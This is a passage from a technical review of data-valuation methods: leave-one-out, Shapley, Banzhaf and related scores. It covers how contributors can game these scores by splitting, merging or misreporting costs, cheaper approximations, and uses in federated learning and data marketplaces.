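A contributor can also split a dataset and submit each part under a different name, without copying anything. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that it raises the contributor's expected total Shapley value when the records come from one population and the expected utility meets a condition on its third differences. When returns are diminishing, this condition means that the gain from each extra record shrinks by less and less, which is common in machine learning.

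Suppose successive batches of data add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points of utility, and contributors P and Q hold two batches each. Either contributor's data alone yields 12 points and both together yield 15, so each contributor has a Shapley value of 7.5. If P registers its two batches as separate companies, Q adds 12, 6 or 3 points depending on whether it joins first, second or third. Q's Shapley value falls to the average of these, 7, and the total for P's two companies rises to 8.

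The same split costs P money under LOO. As one contributor, P scores 15 − 12 = 3. As two companies, P scores only 1 + 1 = 2, because when one company's batch is removed, the other's partly makes up for it.

When data are complementary, a contributor can raise its total LOO score by splitting its data across several names. In the earlier example, one hospital's scans and another's diagnoses each scored 10 points, the full value of the two combined. A hospital that held both could collect 20 points by registering them under two names, instead of 10 under one. If it split the data into ten parts, all essential, it would collect 100 points for a model worth 10. Under the Shapley value, the parts would still total 10. A developer who pays by LOO should therefore treat separately registered parts of one record as a warning sign.

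Lee and colleagues tested the attack on royalties for an image generator that they fine-tuned on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They then split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. The two brands' combined Shapley royalties rose substantially, although the images were unchanged. Even with a prompt for a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite each received a larger share than Vodafone.

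They defend against this by calculating a Shapley value for every record and adding up the values of each contributor's records. They prove that this is the only method that meets their versions of the four Shapley axioms and also keeps a contributor's score the same no matter how the others group their data. If each batch in the example stands for a record, P gets 7.5 whether or not it splits. The defence does not stop copying, because a duplicated record still earns a value of its own.

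Summing the LOO scores of single records would also remove any gain from splitting, but it would leave more value unassigned. Each of the four batches scores 1, so P and Q would each receive 2 for a model worth 15.

### Acting as one contributor

Holders of overlapping data can raise their LOO total by merging. The score of two contributors who act as one is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(\{i,j\}) = \mathrm{LOO}(i) + \big[v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{i,j\})\big]$$

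The term in brackets is the value j's data adds after i's data is removed. With diminishing returns, it is at least as large as j's own LOO score, so merging never lowers the pair's total score.

Under leave-one-out scoring, A and B could therefore raise their total from 0 to the 9 points mentioned earlier by licensing their data through a joint company. C would still score 6. If C joined as well, the company would score 18, which is 3 points more than the company and C would score separately. Under the Shapley value, A and B would lose by merging. They receive 11 points in total when separate, but their company would receive 10.5, the average of the 12 points their data is worth alone and the 9 it adds to C's.

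Such a merger need not involve deception. Authors and musicians, for example, already license their works through collecting societies. But if A would be willing to sell alone after B left, the joint company is claiming 9 points by threatening to withdraw both members' data, which they would not actually do.

In these examples of overlapping data, contributors can raise their combined LOO score by merging and their combined Shapley value by splitting. A developer should therefore expect them to form blocs if it pays by LOO and to break up if it pays by Shapley value. In either case, the developer needs to know who controls each registered contributor.

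### Misreporting costs

Supplying data has a cost, such as the work of preparing it or the loss of privacy, and usually only the seller knows how high that cost is. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, study a market that asks sellers for their costs and then chooses how much data to buy from each to maximise the value to buyers minus the reported costs. They show that paying sellers by leave-one-out score or Shapley value gives them a reason to lie about their costs.

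Suppose each point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to the developer, and supplying the data costs A $4,000, B $7,000 and C $3,000. If everyone reports honestly, the developer buys from A and C, for a surplus of $18,000 − $7,000 = $11,000. Without A, it would buy from B instead and still have an 18-point model, so A's LOO payment is zero and A loses $4,000. A would do better to report a cost above $7,000 so that the developer buys from B, which would make the same data cost $3,000 more to supply.

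When the developer can vary how much it buys from each seller, the incentive takes a more general form. Let c be seller j's true cost per unit, ĉ the reported cost, and f the amount the seller supplies. Under LOO payments, a small increase in the reported cost changes the seller's profit at the rate

$$\frac{du_j}{d\hat c_j} = (\hat c_j - c_j)\frac{df_j}{d\hat c_j} + \sum_{k \ne j} \hat c_k \frac{df_k}{d\hat c_j}$$

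When j reports its cost honestly, the first term is zero. The second term is the change in the other sellers' costs as the developer buys more or less from them. If the developer buys more from them to replace some of what j no longer supplies, this term is positive and j gains by exaggerating its cost. If the developer buys less from them as well, j gains by understating its cost.

Fan and colleagues simulated a simple market in which one buyer uses three sellers' data to estimate an average. A seller with a true cost factor of 5 would earn the most by reporting a factor of 9 under LOO payments and 8 under Shapley payments. They put the resulting efficiency loss at 2% under LOO and 8% under Shapley, but the formula printed for the LOO figure uses a reported cost of 6, not 9.

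The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, a standard tool of auction theory, corrects the LOO payment by adding what the seller's presence saves on the other sellers' costs:

$$\mathrm{VCG}(j) = \mathrm{LOO}(j) + \big[\text{others' costs without } j\big] - \big[\text{others' costs with } j\big]$$

With A present, the developer doesn't have to buy from B and saves $7,000, so A receives $0 + $7,000 and makes a profit of $3,000. A's report affects only whether the developer buys from A, not the price. A would still receive $7,000 if it reported a cost of $6,000, but would lose the sale if it reported $8,000. C receives $6,000, the same as its LOO payment, because its presence doesn't change what the developer spends on anyone else.

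The Myerson payment is calculated differently but gives the same figures. It equals the seller's reported cost plus the sum, over all higher costs, of the amount the seller would still supply. A would keep the sale at any cost up to $7,000, so it receives $4,000 + $3,000 = $7,000. Fan and colleagues prove that this is the lowest payment that makes honesty each seller's best choice and never leaves an honest seller with a loss. They also show that it equals the VCG payment when nothing restricts how much the market can buy from each seller.

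VCG still requires a leave-one-out calculation for each seller, which is in some ways harder because the developer has to work out what it would have bought without that seller. VCG also protects against a seller lying alone, but sellers can still gain by colluding. If B reported a cost so high that the developer would never buy from it, A's payment would rise from $7,000 to $9,000, and the two could share the extra $2,000.

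The developer can afford these payments for some data but not for all. The payments to A and C total $13,000 for a model worth $18,000. But if two hospitals hold complementary data worth $10,000 together and each has costs of $1,000, VCG pays each hospital $9,000, and the developer loses $8,000. Fan and colleagues show that buyers can cover the payments without a loss when returns diminish, but they have no solution for complementary data.

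All of this assumes whoever runs the market knows what the model is worth to its buyers. If buyers can misstate this value too, no payment rule can guarantee honest reports, voluntary participation and efficient trade all at once without an outside subsidy.

### Clients who calculate their own scores

In federated learning, a client may be able to manipulate its LOO score without any of these tactics, by misreporting it. Under secure aggregation, as described earlier, only the client can subtract its own update from the combined model, so the server sends it the test set and relies on the score it reports. The server cannot request the sum of the other updates, because subtracting that from the full sum would reveal the client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

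C could raise its score from 6 to 16 by reporting that the model without its update gains only 2 points instead of the true 12, and the server would have no direct way to check. A and B could change their scores from zero to any plausible number just as easily. A client that has the test set could also train on it, which would raise its measured contribution without improving the model for real users.

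Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that clients train honestly, because they all want a good model, and become selfish only when scoring starts. This assumption is reasonable for a group of hospitals that will all use the model, but if clients are selfish during scoring, self-reported LOO scores are a poor basis for dividing money. The researchers' Everybody-Else score excludes a client's own report from that client's score, but clients can still lower one another's scores.

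Even if the server gives up secure aggregation and retrains without each client, clients may still be able to manipulate their scores, because they control the data that go into each retraining. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a client can do this when the server scores the client's data in blocks and adds up the results. The client trains honestly on the full model, then supplies good data for the retrainings that count in its favour and bad data for those that count against it. In the paper's experiments, the attack raised a client's Shapley value by up to 210% and its LOO score by four orders of magnitude. The LOO increase is probably so large because the honest scores were close to zero.

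For example, suppose the server scores the two halves of C's data separately. The model gains 18 points with all the data and 17 when either half is left out, so each half scores 1 and C's total is 2 if C is honest. If C spoils both retrainings so that the model gains only 10 points each time, each half scores 8 and C's total rises to 16.

Under LOO, a client can't manipulate its own score this way if the server leaves out all of its data at once, because the client then takes no part in the retraining that determines that score. It could still lower a rival's score, because it takes part in the retraining without that rival. For example, if C supplied better data than usual when the server left out B, the model would do better without B, and B's score would fall.

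## Scores that improve on leave-one-out at modest cost

Leave-one-out (LOO) measures what a contributor adds to only one coalition, the one made up of all the other contributors. A developer can also measure what the contributor adds to smaller coalitions by training a few more models. The option that takes the least compute is to train one model for each contributor on that contributor's data alone.

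### Include-one-in

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call the resulting score include-one-in (IOI):

$$\mathrm{IOI}(i) = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

In the running example, A, B and C have IOI scores of 12, 12 and 9. These add up to 33, although the model is worth only 18, because A and B each get full credit for the data they share. IOI gives too little credit when data are complementary. If two hospitals' records are useless apart but worth 18 points together, IOI gives each hospital 0, while LOO gives each 18.

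Averaging the two scores offsets these errors:

$$\alpha(i) = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{LOO}(i) + \mathrm{IOI}(i)\big]$$

Each hospital then scores 9, which is its Shapley value. A, B and C score 6, 6 and 7.5, close to their Shapley values of 5.5, 5.5 and 7. The average takes up to 2n + 2 trainings, including one for the baseline. For the 22 health centres, that means up to 46 trainings, compared with 23 for LOO alone.

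### Derivation: when the average equals the Shapley value

The following derivation uses the dividends defined earlier and sets v(none) to zero. IOI is the contributor's own dividend, and LOO is the sum of all the dividends that involve the contributor. The average therefore counts the contributor's own dividend in full and every other one at half, whereas the Shapley value counts the dividend of a group S at 1/|S|. The difference is

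$$\alpha(i) - \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 3} \left(\frac12 - \frac{1}{|S|}\right) d(S)$$

Pairs don't contribute to the difference between the average and the Shapley value, because both give each member half of the pair's dividend. If contributors interact only in pairs, so that every larger group has a dividend of zero, the average equals the Shapley value for everyone.

With three contributors, the converse also holds, because the difference is d(ABC)/6. With four or more, the dividends of larger groups can cancel. For example, if every group of three has a dividend of 1 and the group of four has a dividend of −2, the difference is 3/6 − 2/4 = 0. This cannot happen if the two scores also agree within every smaller group. Agreement within each group of three makes its dividend zero, the same argument then applies to groups of four, and so on. So the average equals the Shapley value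 within every group exactly when contributors interact only in pairs.

Game theorists call such a utility 2-additive. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) defines a k-additive game as one in which no group of more than k players has any interaction of its own. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) uses such games to estimate Shapley values. With 22 contributors, there would be 253 numbers to estimate if only single and pair effects were allowed, and 1,793 if groups of three were added.

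In the running example, d(ABC) is 3, so the average is 0.5 too high for each contributor. With three contributors, the error is always the same for all of them, so subtracting a third of the total excess from each score gives the exact Shapley values. Driessen and Funaki prove in *Coincidence of and collinearity between game theoretic solutions* that, for a class of games, the Shapley value is a weighted combination of two simpler solutions. One adds an equal share of LOO's remainder to each LOO score, which gives 4, 4 and 10 here. The other starts from the IOI scores and shares the difference from v(N) equally, which gives 7, 7 and 4. Their midpoint is 5.5, 5.5 and 7, which are the Shapley values.

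The pairs-only assumption becomes less realistic as the number of contributors grows. On the earlier learning curve, k equally useful contributors produce a gain of 20 − 20/√(k + 1) points. With 100 contributors, each has an IOI score of 5.86 and a LOO score of 0.01, which average to 2.93, but a Shapley value of only 0.18. Rescaling would correct the total, but IOI would still make up more than 99% of every score, so the scores would reflect little of what a contributor adds to a coalition of moderate size.

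### The Fair-Private score

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' Fair-Private score is this average, rescaled to add up to the utility of the full coalition:

$$\mathrm{FP}(i) = \frac{\alpha(i)}{\sum_j \alpha(j)}\, v(N)$$

The score gives A, B and C 5.54, 5.54 and 6.92. It is designed for federated learning with secure aggregation, where a client can compute both halves without further training. For the LOO half, the client uses the subtraction described earlier, and for IOI it adds its update to the round's starting model. With nine clients, that update is a ninth of the client's change, so IOI does not measure a model trained fully on the client's data.

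Fair-Private meets the efficiency, symmetry and null player axioms, but rescaling makes it violate linearity. It also credits some contributions that LOO misses. In the earlier example, where A, B and D are worth 10, 8 and 10 alone and every larger coalition is worth 10, all three LOO scores are zero. The Fair-Private scores are 3.57, 2.86 and 3.57, near the Shapley values of 3.67, 2.67 and 3.67. If B cleans its data and v(B) rises to 9, its Fair-Private score rises to 3.10. But with four or more contributors, the score leaves out some coalition sizes, so two contributors can still get the same score when one is better than the other.

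Fair-Private is seriously vulnerable to copying. If C enters its data under ten names in the running example, each copy has an LOO score of 0 but an IOI score of 9. C then receives 14.2 of the 18 points, compared with 8.5 under the Shapley value. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume there are no fake identities, which is reasonable for a consortium of known hospitals but not for an open data market.

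### The Everybody-Else score

Clients compute their own Fair-Private scores, so they can lie about them. The Everybody-Else score instead relies on reports from the other clients. Each client j measures how much the others add to its data, v(N) − v(j), and how much they achieve without it, v(N without j) − v(none). Let r(j) be the average of these two figures. Before rescaling, client i's score is

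$$\mathrm{EE}(i) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{j \ne i} r(j)$$

In the running example, the reports of A, B and C are 12, 12 and 10.5. A's score is (12 + 10.5)/4 = 5.625, B's is the same, and C's is (12 + 12)/4 = 6. Rescaling these to a total of 18 gives 5.87, 5.87 and 6.26. The paper's printed formula has i instead of j in the denominator of the rescaling, so implementing it literally would give every client the same score.

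The correct formula comes close to equal payment anyway. With v(none) at zero, r(j) equals v(N) − α(j), so the score before rescaling is

$$\mathrm{EE}(i) = \frac{(n-1)\,v(N) - \sum_j \alpha(j) + \alpha(i)}{(n-1)^2}$$

Only the last term in the numerator differs between clients, so Everybody-Else ranks clients in the same order as Fair-Private but makes the differences between them smaller. Suppose nine clients share $10,000 and their α scores add up to v(N). A client whose data are useless receives $1,094, and a client who contributes twice the average receives $1,128.

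The Everybody-Else score meets efficiency and symmetry but fails the null player axiom. In the paper's example, A adds nothing to any coalition, B always adds 1 and C always adds 2. A's Shapley value is zero, but its Everybody-Else score is 3/4, a quarter of the total. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a small sacrifice, because a real free-rider would send noise or random weights rather than a zero update, which the server could easily detect. This defence is weak if the scores determine payments, since a client who sends harmless noise would still receive almost a full share.

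Rescaling also weakens the protection against lying. A client's report does not enter its own score directly, but it does enter the total by which the server divides. If C claims that its data alone match the full model and that the others achieve nothing without it, A's and B's scores fall and C's rises from 6.26 to 9. The gain is smaller in larger groups. With nine equal clients, the same lie raises a client's share from 11.1% to 12.5%, compared with 52.9% under Fair-Private. Leaving out the rescaling would remove the gain, but the scores would no longer satisfy efficiency. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest combining the reports by their median or screening out anomalous ones, so that a client cannot lower its rivals' scores.

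### How well the two scores match the Shapley value

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared both scores with Shapley values from full retraining, in the nine-client experiments described earlier:

| Dataset | Fair-Private: rank correlation | Everybody-Else: rank correlation | Fair-Private: distance | Everybody-Else: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.459 | 0.649 |
| Brain-MRI | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.205 | 0.775 |
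| PatchCamelyon | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.304 | 0.308 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.137 | 0.352 |

The rank correlations are between 0.83 and 0.98 for both scores, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for LOO. This is a large improvement for one extra evaluation per client. The paper's tables do not include IOI on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from IOI and how much from averaging.

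By the algebra above, the two scores should have the same rank correlations. They should also have the same distances, because the distance measure subtracts the lowest score and divides by the mean, which removes the compression. The differences in the table must therefore come from something other than the formulas, such as separate training runs. Because the measure removes the compression, the distances also do not show how close to equal the Everybody-Else payments are.

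Agreement with the per-round Shapley value fell as the number of clients grew, but much less than it did for LOO. Fair-Private's correlation was 0.94 to 0.98 with six clients and 0.84 to 0.87 with fifteen. The cosine similarity between a client's model and the combined one, which also needs no individual updates on the server, had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.21 when there were nine clients.

### Sampling joining orders and coalitions

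The remaining options also measure coalitions of intermediate size. A developer can draw joining orders at random, record what each contributor adds on arrival, and average the results to estimate each contributor's Shapley value. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. The estimates add up to v(N), because the contributions do so in every order. With 22 health centres, 100 orders require up to 2,102 training runs. If a centre's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 2 points, its estimate has a standard error of 0.2 points.

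Pairing each order with its reverse, known as antithetic sampling, often reduces the error. A contributor who comes first in one order comes last in the other, so the pair gives that contributor the average of IOI and LOO. If contributors interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give everyone's exact Shapley value, by the same reasoning as in the derivation. This takes up to 2n trainings, two fewer than calculating IOI and LOO for everyone. When larger groups interact, though, the scores depend on the order chosen. In the running example, the order A, B, C and its reverse give scores of 6, 4.5 and 7.5, so A scores higher than B although their data are identical.

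Alternatively, the developer can pick a coalition size at random, then a random coalition of that size, and measure what one contributor adds to it. This also estimates the Shapley value without bias, but the estimates may not add up to v(N), and each measurement takes two trainings. A joining order needs fewer trainings per measurement, because most results are used twice, as the result after one contributor joins and before the next does. Sampling by size is more attractive once the developer has the IOI and LOO scores, because these are exact for the smallest and largest sizes and only the sizes in between need sampling.

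### DU-Shapley

Garrido-Lucero and colleagues propose DU-Shapley (discrete uniform Shapley), which replaces random coalitions with random records. It pools the records of everyone except contributor i and draws samples of evenly spaced sizes:

$$\psi_i = \frac1n \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \big[u(D^{(k)} \cup D_i) - u(D^{(k)})\big]$$

Here Dᵢ is contributor i's data, u is the performance of a model trained on the given records, and D⁽ᵏ⁾ is a sample k times the size of the others' average dataset. The term is IOI at k = 0, where the sample is empty, and LOO at k = n − 1, where it contains all the others' data. DU-Shapley also uses one sample for each size in between.

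The formula has n terms per contributor, or n² for all n contributors. It gives the exact Shapley value if all the data come from one population and all the datasets are the same size. Otherwise it is an approximation whose error shrinks as the number of contributors grows. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues warn that it may work poorly when a few datasets are much larger than the rest.

Tests with 10 and 20 contributors compared estimates from DU-Shapley and two other methods with exact Shapley values, giving each method the same number of samples. On a bank dataset with 20 contributors, the mean squared error was 0.004 for DU-Shapley, 0.06 for random joining orders and 0.04 for orders paired with their reverses. On California housing prices, the figures were 0.003, 0.02 and 0.01.

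Pooling the records loses information about who holds what. In the running example, the middle-sized sample for A would contain some of B's records and some of C's, whereas the real coalitions of that size contain all of B's data or none. DU-Shapley therefore suits a market with many similar suppliers better than one with a few distinctive archives.

### Banzhaf and Beta Shapley

The Banzhaf value is a contributor's average marginal contribution when every coalition has equal weight. For A, B and C, the values are 5.25, 5.25 and 6.75. They add up to 17.25, so the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency. With many contributors, most coalitions are medium-sized. For one of 22 health centres, coalitions of 7 to 14 others have 92% of the weight.

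The Banzhaf value's main practical advantage is that every trained model can be used to score every contributor. Wang and Jia include each contributor in a coalition with probability one half, train a model on that coalition's data, and repeat this m times. A contributor's score is the average utility of the coalitions that include them minus the average utility of those that don't. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue is a simple difference between two such averages. For a given maximum error, the number of trainings grows only with the logarithm of the number of contributors. If utilities have a standard deviation of 3 points both among coalitions with a given centre and among those without it, about 900 trainings bring the standard error to 0.2 points for all 22 centres at once.

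The Banzhaf value resists training noise. In Wang and Jia's tests on 13 datasets, weighting training records by it gave the best accuracy, or tied for the best, on 11. When used to find mislabelled records, it had an average F1 score of 0.33, slightly below the Shapley value's.

Beta Shapley has two parameters that set how much weight each coalition size gets. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, Beta(16,1) gives more weight to small coalitions, and Beta(1,β) approaches leave-one-out as β grows. Kwon and Zou tested several versions on 15 datasets with logistic regression. In one test, they used the scores to look for mislabelled records. In the other, they trained on a quarter of the records, favouring those with high scores.

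| Score | Average F1 for mislabelled records | Average accuracy with a quarter of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley, or Beta(1,1) | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| LOO | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random selection | not applicable | 0.722 |

Performance fell steadily as the weight moved towards large coalitions, and LOO selected worse training sets than chance. But using only the contribution to a single other record gave an F1 score of 0.442, lower than Beta(16,1)'s score, so the smallest coalitions alone are not enough.

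These tests scored single records, and the same weights can mislead when the contributors are organisations with overlapping data. Beta(4,1) gives A and B 9.2 each and C 8, so A and B now rank above C, because small coalitions rarely contain both copies of their data. The scores add up to 26.4 for a model worth 18, so Beta Shapley, like Banzhaf, needs rescaling before it can be used to divide a payment.

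### Scoring during a single training run

In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues used to score GPT2's training data, avoids retraining. Each training step updates the model with the gradients of a small batch of records, and the method treats each step as a separate game. The utility of a group of records is how much the validation loss would fall if the step used only their gradients.

Let gᵢ be the sum of the gradients of contributor i's records in the batch, G the sum for the whole batch, g_val the gradient of the validation loss, H its Hessian and η the learning rate. For a group S with total gradient g_S, the fall in loss is approximately

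$$v(S) \approx \eta\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_S - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_S^\top H g_S$$

The first-order approximation keeps only the first term, which is a sum of separate amounts, one for each contributor. Nobody's contribution then depends on who else is present, so LOO, IOI and the Shapley value all equal η g_valᵀgᵢ.

The second-order term multiplies gradients together two at a time, so contributors interact, but only in pairs. The Shapley value is then exactly the average of LOO and IOI, and LOO differs from it:

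$$\phi_i = \eta\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_i - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_i^\top H G, \qquad \mathrm{LOO}(i) = \phi_i - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_i^\top H (G - g_i)$$

For example, suppose the model has one parameter w, which starts at 0, and the validation loss is (2 − w)². A and B hold identical data, and each raises w by 0.1. Either one alone lowers the loss by 0.39, and together they lower it by 0.76. Each has a LOO score of 0.37 and a Shapley value of 0.38, while the first-order approximation gives each 0.40.

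The method adds up these values over every step of the actual run. The total can be far from a LOO score based on retraining, even though the LOO and Shapley scores nearly coincide within each step. A and B would each receive credit throughout training, although a model retrained without A might be just as good. The total describes how the loss fell during one run, so it does not estimate the retraining-based Shapley value either.

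On GPT2, the approximation of a single step's effect had a relative error below 10% at first order and below 4% at second order. First-order scoring added almost no training time, while second-order scoring roughly doubled training time. Wang and colleagues then removed the training texts with negative values, which made up about 16% of the total under second-order scoring. The retrained model needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss, so the scores contain useful information about quality.

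A contributor's in-run score is the sum of its records' scores, so splitting a dataset among several names doesn't change the total. However, the developer has to choose the validation data before training starts, or save intermediate versions of the model and approximate the scores later. The efficient calculation is designed for plain stochastic gradient descent. For models trained with Adam, a more common optimiser, it uses stochastic gradient descent as a proxy.

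### One model per source of preference data

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut for one kind of fine-tuning. Preference data consist of pairs of responses to a prompt, with one marked as better. Some training methods use them to adjust how much more likely a model is to give one response than another. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, and the developer trains on one source after another, each source changes the log-probabilities by a fixed amount, whatever came before. A coalition's score for a response y is then

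$$\mathrm{score}_S(y) = \log p_0(y) + \sum_{i \in S} \log \frac{p_i(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to y for a particular prompt, and pᵢ(y) is the probability after training on source i alone. For nine sources, the developer trains nine models instead of 511 and calculates the rest, including the LOO scores.

Real training stops before reaching the optimum, so Tamine and colleagues compared the reconstructed scores with those of models trained on three, six and nine sources in turn. Across four families of language model, the differences were at most twice as large as those between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The method can compare fixed responses but cannot generate new ones.

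It also depends on training source by source. If A and B hold identical preference data, training on A and then B applies the same adjustment twice, while training to the optimum on their pooled data applies it once. The reconstructed v(AB) could therefore differ from v(A), so A's LOO score, which is zero in the running example, might not be zero here.

### When the exact Shapley value is affordable

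With five contributors, computing the exact Shapley value takes at most 32 training runs, compared with 6 for leave-one-out. The table compares the options, counting one training run for the baseline where a method uses it.

| Method | 5 contributors | 10 contributors | 22 contributors | What it estimates | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 6 | 11 | 23 | loss if one contributor leaves | efficiency, smaller coalitions |
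| LOO and IOI, averaged | 12 | 22 | 46 | Shapley, if only pairs interact | middle-sized coalitions |
| One order and its reverse | 10 | 20 | 44 | Shapley, if only pairs interact | symmetry |
| 100 joining orders | up to 32 | up to 902 | up to 2,102 | Shapley | some precision |
| DU-Shapley | 42 | 182 | 926 | Shapley, for many similar datasets | who holds which records |
| Banzhaf, sampled | developer's choice | developer's choice | developer's choice | average over all coalitions | efficiency |
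| Beta Shapley, sampled | two per measurement | two per measurement | two per measurement | average weighted by coalition size | efficiency |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | credit within one run | the effect of retraining |
| Exact Shapley | 32 | 1,024 | 4,194,304 | Shapley | nothing except compute |

For five contributors, DU-Shapley requires more computation than the exact Shapley value it approximates. Training noise also affects the exact value less than it affects LOO scores. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard deviation is 0.14 points for a Shapley value based on one training for each of the 32 coalitions and 0.42 for a LOO score based on a single pair of trainings. Spreading 32 trainings over the six models that LOO needs would reduce the LOO score's standard deviation to about 0.18.

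The developer can also use the 32 utilities to compute the LOO scores and the loss if any two or three contributors left together. If training a large model 32 times is too expensive, the developer could estimate the scores with small models, then check the estimates by training the large model with and without one or two of the contributors.

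## Where leave-one-out has been used to score contributors

Researchers have used or considered leave-one-out scores for choosing clients in federated learning, buying data, combining forecasts and sharing royalties. The scores are better suited to deciding whether to keep one contributor than to dividing what all the contributors produced together.

| Use | Who is scored | Utility | Decision | Does LOO suit it? |
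|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | clients | accuracy of the shared model | drop a harmful client | yes, one client at a time |
| Federated learning | clients | accuracy of the shared model | weight clients or divide a reward | no |
| Data marketplaces | sellers | accuracy of the buyer's model | buy or renew one dataset | yes |
| Data marketplaces | sellers | accuracy of the buyer's model | divide the buyer's payment | no |
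| Forecasting | sellers of measurements, or forecasters | reduction in forecast error | keep one data feed or forecaster | yes |
| Generative AI | copyright owners | probability of the content sold, or benchmark performance | license one owner's works | yes |
| Generative AI | copyright owners | probability of the content sold, or benchmark performance | share royalties among all owners | no |

### Federated learning

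A server that combines clients' updates must give each client a weight. The standard method, federated averaging, bases this weight on the size of the client's dataset. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the FRECA scoring method, point out that a dishonest client can overstate how much data it has. LOO avoids this problem because it measures how the model's performance changes when the server leaves out the client's update.

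LOO scores make poor weights, though. In the running example, weights of 0, 0 and 6 would give A and B no influence, leaving the server with a model trained on C's data alone, worth 9 points instead of 18. It is safer to use LOO to find clients with clearly negative scores, remove the worst one, and recalculate the scores before removing another. Even this can miss two attackers who send the same harmful update, just as LOO misses harmful data entered twice. Zhang and colleagues rate LOO as efficient but not resistant to malicious clients, and note that it needs a validation set.

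FRECA needs no validation set. It estimates a "true" update as a weighted average of the clients' updates, with more weight on those closest to the estimate. A client scores higher the less it adds to the total distance from that estimate. This protects the model against outliers, but an honest client with unusual data can also be an outlier. C might score poorly because its data are unusual, which is also why they are hard to replace.

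*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* also rewards agreement. The server gives two clients the same task and pays them one unit if their answers match. It then compares their answers to two different tasks and deducts one unit if those match, so that clients earn nothing on average by guessing or always giving the same answer.

Suppose the tasks have two equally common answers and every client is right 80% of the time. If two clients make mistakes independently, they agree on a shared task with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and on different tasks with probability 0.5, so each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. A and B hold identical data and might always give identical answers, and would then earn 0.5 when paired with each other. With random pairing, A and B would average 0.34 and C 0.18, the reverse of their order under LOO. The method's guarantees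 assume that clients make mistakes independently, which A and B don't do here. Such payments can encourage clients to do the work honestly when there is no trusted test set, but they don't measure how much worse the model would be without a client.

### Parties with different features of the same people

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people. A bank might know which customers repaid their loans, while a phone company knows how the same customers pay their bills. In *A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2024) list LOO as one of four main families of scoring methods. The other three are based on the Shapley value, each party's data individually, and the interactions between parties. The survey covers scores for single features and for whole parties, used for purposes such as selecting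 features and allocating payments. Cui and colleagues find no consensus on what these scores should achieve, and no method that is best for every task.

One party usually holds the outcomes that the model has to predict, and nobody can train the model without them. Suppose that party is a bank whose own data give a gain of 10 points, and that adding a phone company's data raises the gain to 14. The bank's LOO score is 14 and the phone company's is 4. These add up to 18, although the total gain is only 14. Their Shapley values are 12 and 2. The phone company's LOO score measures what its data add for the bank, so the bank should pay at most what those 4 points are worth. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally, which is one reasonable outcome of a negotiation, but the bank could pay more than that and still benefit.

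A departure also has a more immediate effect here than in ordinary federated learning because, as Cui and colleagues explain, each party must supply outputs from its part of the model for every prediction. If the phone company left, the bank's existing model would immediately lose some of its inputs. Accuracy might fall by 9 points until the bank retrained the model, then recover to 4 points below its original level. The standard LOO score is 4, the loss that remains after retraining. The bank needs the 9-point figure to decide how much notice the phone company should have to give.

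### Data marketplaces

Some proposed marketplaces would pay sellers according to how much their data improve a model. In *Dealer* (2020), a broker pays data owners and sells versions of a model with different levels of privacy protection. The paper proposes paying by Shapley value because LOO gives duplicated records a score of zero. But that zero is useful to a broker deciding what to buy, because a broker with one copy has no reason to pay for another.

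Tian, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces*, also chose the Shapley value for their prototype. They cite two fairness axioms, symmetry and null player, and experiments in which the Shapley value was better than LOO at separating good data from bad. LOO meets both axioms, so neither is a reason to prefer the Shapley value. Their introduction also mentions efficiency, which is a better reason because LOO doesn't meet it.

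The prototype addresses a problem that also affects LOO. A buyer who can inspect the data to score them no longer needs to buy them, while sellers who do the scoring can manipulate it. Each seller first gives the buyer a small sample. The buyer trains models on many random subsets of the samples and uses the results to train a predictor, which estimates a model's performance from its training data. The buyer and sellers then apply the predictor to the full datasets using secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs.

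With such a predictor, LOO loses much of its computational advantage over the Shapley value, because neither score requires further training. Prediction errors could also exceed small LOO scores. If the predictor is often wrong by half a point, a seller whose true score is 0.2 could easily appear harmful.

These designs were ahead of commercial practice. Tian and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no existing marketplace platform supported Shapley pricing, and that some gave buyers only samples to judge quality by.

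### Regression and forecasting markets

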